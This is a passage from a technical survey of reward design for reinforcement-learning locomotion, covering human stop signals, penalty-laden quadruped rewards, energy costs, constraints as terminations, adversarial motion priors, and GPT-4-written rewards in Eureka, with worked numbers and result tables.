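The objection is much weaker if a person decides when to stop, because the ending is then itself human feedback. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, treat such a decision as evidence of unspecified costs. A passenger who stops a self-driving car may have disliked several manoeuvres in a row, not just the last one.

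In their model, each action has an unknown cost, and the costs add up to a total C. The probability that the observer stops the agent at the next moment is:

1/(1 + exp(b − C))

The number b describes the observer's patience. If b = 5, the probability of a stop is 0.7 per cent when C is 0, 12 per cent when C is 3 and 50 per cent when C is 5. The agent estimates the costs by finding values that make the observed stops likely. Moments without a stop also help, because they suggest that the recent actions were acceptable.

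The agent then adds the estimated total to its observations, so that it can drive more carefully after annoying the passenger, and discounts future rewards by the probability that the passenger will let it continue. The practical version counts only costs from a recent stretch of driving, as though the passenger forgot older mistakes.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game with a reward for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. For another, five people watched recorded drives and marked where they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on these 512 stops and used it as the passenger. The table gives the average reward, excluding any penalties used in training.

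| Training method | Passenger dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Learned costs, also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Learning the costs worked better than a fixed penalty in both versions, but subtracting them from the reward helped in only one. The scores measure the reward the car collected before it was stopped or the game ended. They do not directly measure whether a passenger would have been comfortable. No person stopped the car during training.

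Even a reliable observer can leave a task badly specified, because a stop shows the agent that something was wrong but not what to do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a spacecraft that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid all stops by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. When trained with an earlier method that learned only to avoid stops, it stayed in the air.

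Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's, only the best policy is never stopped. If the supervisor stops just one bad action in one state, a huge range of policies is never stopped, including many useless ones. Gym's termination rule for Hopper lies between these extremes, because a robot can satisfy it by hopping, shuffling or standing still.

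They solve the problem by starting from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, for instance one trained to imitate demonstrations. The agent loses a point for each stop and is also penalised for departing from the initial policy. The stops rule out some behaviours, and the initial policy helps to choose among the rest. In their experiments, this consistently improved performance, even when stops were rare or uninformative.

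Human observers are less consistent than Gym's health check. According to *MILE* (2025), whether people intervene depends on what they expect the robot to do next, so the same state can lead to different decisions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore models when people intervene separately from how they correct the robot. In a study of eight people supervising a simulated robot, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

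People also react late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports poor results from treating all 30 steps before an intervention as mistakes, probably because some of them were good. Treating everything before the last few steps as good also worked poorly. Gym ends a Hopper episode on the exact step at which the torso leaves the permitted range, so the end of the episode marks when the robot went wrong far more precisely than a person could.

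## Penalties, energy costs and constraints for usable gaits on legged robots

A simulated Hopper that rolls or shakes wastes only computing time. On a physical robot, a vibrating gait can burn out the motors, and a gait that drags or slams the feet can damage the legs. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), who trained a real four-legged robot in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warned that extensive trial and error can damage such robots. Most groups therefore train in simulation and copy the finished policy to the robot, so the gait has to work on a body that never quite matches the simulated one.

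### A reward with nineteen terms

Many current rewards descend from those in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which simulated thousands of robots at once. The paper calls its rewards "relatively straightforward" and does not prescribe a gait, though *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) counts about a dozen terms in them.

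Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, use nineteen terms for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. An operator commands a linear velocity v* and a turning speed ω*, and two terms reward the robot for matching them:

- linear velocity: 5 × exp(−|v* − v|)
- turning speed: 5 × exp(−|ω* − ω|/2)

The robot earns 5 points per step for matching the commanded linear velocity exactly, 3.0 for an error of 0.5 metres per second, and 1.8 for an error of 1 metre per second. Unlike Gym's Hopper, it gains nothing by going faster than commanded.

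Other projects square the error and divide it by a constant that sets how much error the reward tolerates. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026), which trains a four-legged robot with an arm to cope with failed leg motors, uses exp(−(v* − v)²/σ²) with σ = 0.25. An error of 0.1 metres per second then earns 85 per cent of the maximum, and one of 0.5 earns only 2 per cent. A narrow curve encourages precision but gives a policy little guidance early in training, because every large error earns almost nothing. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) widens the curve on difficult terrain, where the robot often could not reach the commanded speed.

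The other three positive terms in the Go1 reward concern the feet. Two, each with a weight of 5, reward keeping the feet in the air longer than 0.175 seconds and lifting them about 8 centimetres. The third, with a weight of 10, rewards the timing of the steps. It multiplies six scores, two for pairs of feet that should move together and four for pairs that should alternate, so one badly timed pair can reduce the whole term to almost nothing. This reward specifies how the robot should walk, contrary to the advice of Sutton and Barto.

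The remaining fourteen terms are penalties:

| What the penalty measures | Weight | Fault it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Joints at their position limit | −100 | Joints hitting their limits for a single time step |
| Joints at their speed limit | −10 | Motors running too fast |
| Thigh contact | −10 | Unstable gaits in which the thighs touch something |
| Tilt of the body | −5 | Leaning |
| Roll and pitch speed of the body | −2 | Rocking |
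| Change in action since the last step | −1.5 | Jerky commands |
| Calf contact | −1 | Calves scraping the ground when the robot walks backwards |
| Differences in air time between feet | −1 | Limping |
| Speed of feet that touch the ground | −1 | Slipping |
| Distance from the standing joint angles | −0.75 | Sprawling legs |
| Joint speed | −0.015 | Needlessly fast leg movements |
| Joint torque | −0.0005 | Strained motors |
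| Joint acceleration | −0.0002 | Vibration |
| Squared force on the feet | −0.00002 | Hard landings |

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz saw the joint-limit and calf faults in earlier training attempts. They also explain that the thigh penalty improved stability and that the force penalty lowers the risk of damage. For most of the other rows, the fault can be inferred from the quantity measured.

A small weight can still produce a large penalty, because the quantities have different units. The robot loses 0.07 points when a foot presses on the ground with 60 newtons, and 1.8 points when a foot lands with 300 newtons. It loses 100 points when a single joint is at its position limit, which is ten times what it can earn in the same step by matching both commanded speeds perfectly.

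The finished policy worked on the real robot without further training. It walked on gravel, sand and slopes, reached 2 metres per second and stayed on its feet through three increasingly hard kicks. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's own controller. This success depended on the simulator as well as the reward, since Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had serious trouble with the transfer until they added a learned model of the motors to the simulator. They do not report results with each reward term removed in turn, so it is unclear whether all nineteen are needed.

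With so many penalties, the total reward can drop below zero, which can make falling worthwhile because it ends the episode. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting each step's reward at 1, subtracting the penalties and replacing any negative total with zero. The penalties for missing the speed and height targets can total 1.2, enough to bring the reward to zero on their own. Once the reward is zero, further faults don't reduce it, and a robot that is doing badly may get no reward for a small improvement.

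### A cost on energy

Several of these penalties discourage wasted effort in one form or another. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced them with a single cost on energy. Their robot was the Unitree A1, which has four legs and weighs about 12 kilograms. With v for forward speed and v* for its target, the reward per step was:

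20v* − 20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power

The reward is an alive bonus that grows with the target speed, minus penalties for speed error and energy use. The energy penalty is based on power, which is the sum over all motors of torque times joint speed. A robot that stands still earns zero, because its speed error cancels the bonus and its joints do no work. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, a robot moving at exactly that speed earns 18 points minus its energy penalty.

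Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, and each policy learned a different gait. The table compares the policies' energy use per metre in simulation with that of a conventional controller that has a programmed sequence of footfalls.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
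| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all feet landing at about the same time | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The reward contains no term for footfalls, but the gait that uses the least energy depends on speed. When Fu and colleagues programmed the conventional controller to use each gait at a range of speeds, walking needed the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at high speeds. Biologists had explained horses' gait changes in the same way.

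The real robot used the same footfall patterns as the simulated one. Its average speeds were 0.40, 0.91 and 1.71 metres per second, and the fastest gait exceeded its target speed by 14 per cent.

All the policies trained without the energy cost tapped their feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors. When the reward included the energy cost, the values of five common penalties (on torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and actions) all fell during training, although none of these penalties was part of the reward.

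The same experiments show the method's limits. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. They had to train the three policies separately and then have a fourth imitate them early in its training. All ten runs on flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits, so they trained the successful policies on slightly bumpy ground.

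Termination conditions also shaped the gaits. Episodes ended when the robot's height fell below 0.28 metres, or when it rolled by more than 0.4 radians or pitched by more than 0.2 radians, the same pitch limit as for Hopper. The energy cost therefore only had to distinguish among fairly upright gaits. For rough ground, Fu and colleagues suggest adding penalties for hard impacts, because an efficient gait can still damage the robot.

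The definition of energy also needs care. One formula subtracts the energy a motor absorbs while braking, as though the robot could recover all of it. Zhong and colleagues instead square each motor's power, which penalises braking as much as pushing. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues rely on energy alone to produce a usable gait. Zhong and colleagues' energy penalty is one of 17 terms for walking, and Wu and colleagues include one among 15.

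### Constraints that cut off future reward

Some requirements have a natural limit. For example, the motors of Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. If the reward is a weighted sum, the designer has to find a torque penalty that keeps the robot below this limit, and the robot may still exceed it whenever doing so earns enough reward from other terms.

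A constraint sets the limit directly. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained several legged robots with a mixture of rewards and constraints and had to tune only one reward coefficient, but their method needs a modified learning algorithm. Chane-Sane and colleagues developed a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations, which is based on early termination. Each violation can end the flow of reward, with a probability that increases with the size of the violation.

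The calculation has four steps:

1. For each constraint i, measure the excess cᵢ over the limit. If a motor applies 4 newton-metres, the excess is 1. If the robot respects the limit, the excess is 0.
2. Divide the excess by mᵢ, a running average of the largest recent excess for that constraint, and cap the result at 1. If mᵢ is 2, the result is 0.5.
3. Multiply by pᵢ, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for this constraint. If pᵢ is 0.25, the result is 0.125.
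4. Take the largest result over all constraints. This is the termination probability δ.

As a formula:

δ = max over i of [pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)]

The algorithm then multiplies the reward for the current step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can practise returning to the permitted range, which it could not do if a violation ended the episode.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so that its return is 100 if it respects every limit. One step with δ = 0.125 lowers the return to 87.5. If the robot violates the limit to the same degree at every step, its return is:

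0.875/(1 − 0.99 × 0.875) = 6.5

Because of the running average, the same violation gives a larger δ as the robot improves. When the largest recent excess shrinks from 2 newton-metres to 1, an excess of 1 newton-metre gives a δ of 0.25 instead of 0.125. However, only the worst violation counts at each step, so reducing a lesser one brings no immediate benefit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for foot forces above 50 newtons, so violating these constraints could cut off all future reward. For the other constraints, pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot violate them early on while it learned to walk. There were more than 60 constraints, counting each joint and foot separately.

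The method requires non-negative rewards. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the method to a robot with a camera, therefore adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces negative totals with zero.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full termination at any violation, as in the work of Sun and colleagues | 0 | not applicable |
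| Constraints as Terminations with every pᵢ set to 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, which adds penalties for violations to the learning objective | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strict methods failed completely. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues had succeeded with early termination on Hopper, but avoiding falls is much easier for an untrained robot than satisfying 60 constraints at once.

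The comparison with penalties is less conclusive than it looks, because Chane-Sane and colleagues did not test a well-tuned plain weighted sum of the kind used in the Go1 reward. They tested N-P3O, which is a more specialised algorithm. N-P3O also struggled to learn with constraints on the timing and number of foot contacts, so they had to give it rewards for these instead.

They then tested the method on the real Solo-12, which climbed stairs forwards and sideways, walked up a slope and stepped onto a platform about as high as its body. Cameras around the course tracked the robot's position, which was used to compute its map of the ground. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle.

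| Version | Average success | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Style constraints active everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style constraints on flat ground only, speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Style constraints on flat ground only, speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The style constraints included keeping the body level, which keeps the walk tidy on flat ground but hinders a robot that has to tilt to climb. Switching off the style constraints on rough ground more than doubled the success rate.

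Treating speed as a constraint rather than a reward helped most on the sideways stairs, where success rose from 42.5 to 85 per cent. The version with a speed reward often did not attempt to climb them. The version with a speed constraint broke the torque limit more often, and Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it was more likely to try unsafe movements to reach its target speed.

Constraints make the designer's choices easier to understand but do not remove them. The torque limit of 3 newton-metres comes from the motors, but requiring a foot to stay in the air for 0.25 seconds and two feet to touch the ground while walking reflects the designer's idea of a good gait. If such a requirement is wrong, it can rule out a movement the robot needs, as the level-body constraint did on the stairs.

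### A robot that was meant to roll

Hopper rolled when it was not meant to. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (Sripada and Warrier, 2025) describes the opposite problem with TARS3D, a 25-centimetre copy of the block-shaped robot TARS from the film *Interstellar*, which can both walk and roll. TARS3D has four legs side by side that swing at the hip and can change length. When the legs spread out in the right pattern, their curved feet act like the ends of eight spokes on a rimless wheel.

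Sripada and Warrier first calculated a rolling gait, and the real robot rolled at about 0.51 metres per second. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation to look for other gaits. The reward favoured moving forward and staying upright, and penalised energy use, large actions and joint-limit violations. The robot learned a walk that differed from the one they had calculated. Its outer legs stepped while its inner legs mostly hovered for balance.

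To encourage rolling, they added a reward for angular velocity, but adjusting the reward terms alone never made the robot roll properly. It hopped like a frog and twisted as it went when the reward for moving towards the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for angular velocity dominated. Rocking can earn the angular velocity reward if rotation in both directions counts, although the paper does not give the formula.

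The robot learned to roll only when Sripada and Warrier locked its outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which put the legs in the shape of a wheel. Its movement then closely matched the gait they had calculated. Locking the joints ruled out most of the robot's possible movements, so it only had to learn from the reward how to use those that remained.

Some reward might still have produced rolling. The upright bonus may have worked against it, and Sripada and Warrier do not say how many reward settings they tried or whether they kept the bonus. Even if rolling would have earned a high return, the robot may never have found it, because several joints must reach the right positions before any of them helps. In Hopper, a robot that has fallen over can start to roll from where it lies, without first positioning its joints.

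When trained on uneven ground, the robot always learned to walk instead of roll. A policy that learned to roll on flat ground stayed stable on bumps of up to 1 centimetre, succeeded about a quarter of the time on bumps of 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres and failed on larger ones.

### Weights found by trial and error

Long reward sums work on real robots, which is the best argument for them, and they are easy to extend. When Dowdy and Chagas Vaz saw the robot's calves scraping the ground, they could add a penalty for it without changing the learning algorithm. However, designers find the weights by trial and error, and weights that work in one setting may fail in another.

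In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then tested the consequences of this practice in a small grid world, where an agent must spend as much time as possible without being hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

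They trained agents with 5196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One reward that did very badly with a discount factor of 0.99 did well with 0.8. They also compared four learning algorithms in pairs, using 107 rewards, and the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

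Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for this task in an hour. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the finished reward failed in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants judged how good each situation was by itself and did not consider how the rewards would add up over time.

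Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

A grid world with four numbers is far simpler than a walking robot, and a robot's designer can watch the gait and correct it over months. Legged-robot projects also use less varied learning methods than these tests did. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, Zhong and colleagues, Chane-Sane and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all use PPO with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward that works only with these settings can still work for all four projects, but it would be a poor basis for comparing PPO with another algorithm.

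The published weights suggest that some values carry over between projects and others do not. Wu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both used the Unitree Go2, although only Zhong and colleagues gave it an arm. Five of their weights are identical:

| Term | Wu and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the linear velocity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Matching the turning speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
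| Squared joint torque | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Squared joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 |
| Squared change in action | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Squared vertical speed of the body | −2.0 | −0.02 |
| Squared roll and pitch speed | −0.05 | −0.001 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | −5.0 |

The penalty on vertical speed differs by a factor of 100 between projects, and weights also change with the task within a single project. Wu and colleagues reduce the vertical speed penalty to zero once their robot walks steadily on rough ground, where its body has to move up and down. For fast running on flat ground, they increase the penalty on body height to stop the robot from sagging and add a penalty for asymmetrical hips. Zhong and colleagues double the penalty on body posture when the robot starts using its arm.

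Wu and colleagues trained a robot to run, and it reached 4 metres per second with its feet close together. Their reward probably contributed to this narrow gait, because it includes a penalty for hips that move away from their default angles. They added this penalty to stop the thighs from spreading during fast running. They say, however, that the gait emerged without explicit constraints on the motion.

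Wu and colleagues also found that the gait depends on the order in which speed commands are introduced during training. When the robot had to follow the full range of commands from the start, it often leapt or moved its legs very rapidly. Starting with slow commands produced steadier gaits. The reward terms and their weights therefore do not fully determine how the robot will move.

A high training score was also a poor guide to behaviour on the real robot. Wu and colleagues took a policy that had done well in training but much worse on the Go2, and tested it in a second simulator with separate measures of speed tracking, safety and quality of motion. They then compared the results with measurements from the robot. The second simulator's average error for speed tracking was 0.056, against 0.088 for the training simulator, and its errors for safety and quality were about a third of the training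 simulator's.

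## Reference motions and machine-written rewards as ways to specify a gait

A reward made of many hand-written terms describes a gait one quantity at a time, and somebody has to choose every quantity and its weight. Researchers have tried to avoid this work by learning a style of movement from recordings or by having a large language model write the reward as code. Both methods still need the designer's idea of a natural gait in some form, and both have produced odd movements where it was missing.

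### A style reward learned from recordings

DeepMimic compared a character with a recording moment by moment. That suits a single backflip, but a robot following changing speed commands has to switch between movements and sometimes make movements that nobody recorded. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore used an adversarial motion prior, a discriminator like the one in GAIL.

The discriminator receives two consecutive states and outputs a number D. Its training target is 1 for recorded movement and −1 for movement by the simulated character. The style reward is:

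r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

This gives 1 point when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and nothing when D is −1. The character also has a task reward, for instance for moving at a commanded speed, and the two count equally:

r = 0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_style

Training repeats four steps:

1. The character acts under its current policy, and the program calculates both rewards.
2. The program stores the movement in a buffer, together with movement from earlier rounds.
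3. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from the recordings and the buffer.
4. PPO updates the policy to increase the combined return.

As the character improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences. An extra penalty keeps the discriminator's output from changing steeply around the recorded data. Without this penalty, the characters' performance fluctuated widely during training.

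What the discriminator observes also affects the style a character learns. Peng and colleagues gave it the velocity of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis. The vertical axis for these positions always points up, so if a character makes walking movements while lying on its back, its foot positions don't match the reference motion. When they left out the velocities, a character meant to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground.

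Training with an adversarial prior still used early termination on most tasks, ending the episode when any part of the body except the feet touched the ground. The style reward is never negative, so it also works as an alive bonus, like the positive reward in GAIL. One character that was meant to do a front flip learned to shuffle forward instead, which kept it from falling. Methods like DeepMimic can address this by ending the episode when a pose strays too far from the recording. This remedy is not directly available with an adversarial prior, because the prior does not match the character to any particular moment of a recording.

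The designer specifies what counts as a natural gait mainly by choosing the recordings. In one task, a humanoid had to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight people, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible return, and it changed gait as the target speed rose. With only walking in the data, it scored 0.46 and never ran. With only running, it scored 0.63 and could not match the slower speeds.

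Suppose, for example, that the task and style rewards each have a weight of 0.5. At a high target speed, walking earns a task reward of 0.4 and a style reward of 0.9, for a total of 0.65. Running earns the full task reward of 1 but a style reward of only 0.1, because the recordings contain no running. Its total is 0.55, so the character walks. If adding running clips raises the style reward for running to 0.9, its total becomes 0.95 and the character runs.

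If nobody can record the wanted movement, someone has to create it. Peng and colleagues also trained a simulated *Tyrannosaurus* from 10.5 seconds of movement, which presumably came from animators, as some of their other clips did.

### Four and a half seconds of a dog

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They took 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and adapted the movements to the robot's body. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the reward for following speed commands at 0.35.

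They compared this policy with one that used the same kind of task reward plus thirteen hand-tuned style terms from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and with another that had no style reward. The table gives the speed each policy reached and its cost of transport, which is the motors' power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

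| Commanded speed | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with the motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed with thirteen style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed with no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport with the motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport with thirteen style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
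| Cost of transport with no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy trained without a style reward followed the speed commands most accurately at three of the four speeds, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, much as Ant reached its target speed by wiggling. Escontrela and colleagues ran this policy only in simulation because it could have damaged the real robot.

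The motion prior reduced the cost of transport by 21 to 32 per cent compared with the thirteen reward terms, although the robot moved 4 to 10 per cent slower than commanded. On the real robot, the gait changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use to evolution, which made dogs efficient movers. They did not test this explanation by imitating a less efficient mover, and other weights for the thirteen terms might have narrowed the gap. Still, a few seconds of motion data replaced the thirteen terms without any loss that would matter on most robots.

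A dog is a good model for the A1 because both have four legs and a similar build. The method is harder to apply to a robot whose build is unlike any animal's.

### Bodies and gaits that the recordings do not fit

Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Walk in Costume*, trained Cosmo, a 25-kilogram humanoid built to look like a film character. Its head weighs 4 kilograms, and protective shells restrict its movement. The researchers adapted recordings of human walking to the robot without accounting for the shells, so the feet overlapped in the reference motion. A human recording also doesn't show how hard Cosmo's feet can safely hit the floor.

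Flores Alvarez and colleagues therefore added rewards for keeping the feet flat, lifting them to the right height and not stumbling. With all the rewards, Cosmo repeated its stepping cycle about 1.9 times per second, and its feet landed with moderate force. When they removed either the foot-height reward or the stumbling reward, the steps became faster and the impact forces spiked. The evidence is traces of foot height and force, not counts of falls or damage, but the rewards were meant to prevent such spikes.

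Human walking clips were not enough for the style data either. Flores Alvarez and colleagues added a standing pose, without which Cosmo nearly jumped when it started to walk. They also added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller based on a model of its physics. Without these recordings, it took rapid little steps and barely lifted its feet, although the foot-height reward was meant to prevent that.

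When the style weight rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the safety score, which measures how the feet behave, fell from 0.720 to 0.679. The standard deviations were around 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. The weight of the safety terms mattered more. The two settings with a safety weight of 0.4 scored about 0.70, and the two with 0.2 scored about 0.57.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, went further and dropped the prior for some gaits. They trained a pair of robot legs with twelve motors to perform five gaits, with a separate policy for each. Their reward is:

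r = (1 − β) × α × r_style + β × r_task

The designer sets α and β for each gait. The style reward can add at most α(1 − β) in one step.

| Gait | α | β | Largest style reward per step | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 97% |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

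Wu and colleagues argue that the prior steadies regular gaits but hinders explosive ones, because it lowers the reward for large, fast movements that the human recordings do not contain. They predict that a strong prior would turn running into a fast walk. They state that selective use beat a uniform prior on all five gaits, but they give no results for the same gait trained both ways. Their training curves compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it, and these tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the prior's effect.

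The humanoid given only walking clips is better evidence for the same mechanism. It also suggests that fast gaits suffer when the recordings lack them, rather than because they are fast. With running clips in the data, that humanoid did run, and other characters learned backflips and cartwheels from clips of one to three seconds. If suitable clips exist, adding them may work as well as removing the prior.

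Hand-written scripts specify most of each gait, including running and jumping, for which the robot had no recording to copy. For every gait except jumping, a sine wave sets target angles for the hips and knees, with a cycle of 0.8 seconds for walking and 0.4 seconds for running. The jump follows a four-second script with a squat, take-off, flight, landing and pause. Even for walking, the prior seems to add little to the script. The term for matching the commanded speed has a weight of 5, or 4 after multiplication by β, whereas the style reward cannot exceed 0.06 if the published numbers apply as printed.

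### Rewards written as program code

A language model has read a great deal about walking and running, so it might supply an idea of a gait without any recording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write rewards for 29 simulated tasks. The system, also called Eureka, works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the code that defines the robot's observations.
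2. It writes 16 reward functions, each made up of named terms.
3. The program trains a policy with each function and measures the result with a separate score for the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with the values of its terms and the task score at intervals during training. The instructions suggest, for example, rescaling or replacing a term whose value hardly changes.
5. It writes 16 revised functions, and the cycle repeats.

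Eureka tries up to 400 reward functions for each task, over five runs of five rounds each. When GPT-4 received only the task score as feedback, without the values of the separate reward terms, average performance on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. For Ant and Humanoid, however, the task score measured only progress towards a distant target. It did not depend on posture or footfalls, so a roll or a wiggle would have scored as well as a run at the same speed. The standard human-written Humanoid reward also included settings for posture, energy use and joint limits, which the task score ignored. Eureka had another advantage because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. However, Ma and colleagues used training settings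 that favoured the human rewards.

In a repeat of the comparison on Gym's Humanoid, Eureka's reward led to a forward speed of 7.68 and the official reward to 5.92. The official reward includes a large alive bonus, so it does not reward speed alone. These results show that GPT-4 could write a reward that produced fast movement, but they do not show that the humanoid ran well.

People can also help the loop by supplying a first draft of the reward. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward on several robot-hand tasks, the result was better than both that reward and Eureka's usual one. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. That would fit the experience with legged robots, where much of the effort goes into finding the weights.

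Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give a language model a more limited role. They start from a trained policy that could be better. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reads descriptions of the policy's episodes and picks out the states where the choice of action mattered most. In these states it suggests a better action and scores the robot's action. The new reward is the standard reward plus a tenth of that score. The table shows the average returns.

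| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3572 | 3640 | 5865 |
| With suggested actions | 3842 | 3804 | 6024 |
| With extra rewards | 3891 | 3957 | 6102 |
| With both | 3987 | 4206 | 6250 |

The gains with both additions range from 7 to 16 per cent. Tan and colleagues report only returns, not how the robots moved. Hopper and Ant kept their standard rewards and their rules for ending an episode, so the language model helped the robots score higher under an existing definition of a gait and did not have to supply one. Tan and colleagues also give Hopper's lean limit as 0.628 radians, about three times Gym's default. If the experiments used that limit, the Hopper scores are not comparable with those from the standard task.

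### A squat jump, a duck walk and a hop on one foot

In one experiment with Eureka, Ma and colleagues wanted Humanoid to run naturally, which they could not express as a score. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time, and a person watched the trained robot's gait and commented in everyday language. The person could explain what was wrong, whereas raters who choose between two clips can only indicate which is better.

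| Reward | What the person noticed | What GPT-4 changed next |
|---|---|---|
| First | The robot moved in forward squat jumps | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty meant to stop jumping |
| Second | It walked like a duck, with its torso very low | Doubled the reward for an upright torso, rewarded height and penalised a low torso |
| Third | It hopped on one foot | Added penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but dropped the terms for height |
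| Fourth | The penalty for a low torso was missing | Restored the penalty |

Each of the first three rewards sounds sensible when described in words, but each led to a movement nobody had asked for. The first reward already favoured forward speed, penalised wasted energy and ended the episode at a fall. It still produced squat jumps, which GPT-4 had no way to predict before someone watched the result. The fourth comment came from reading the reward rather than watching the robot.

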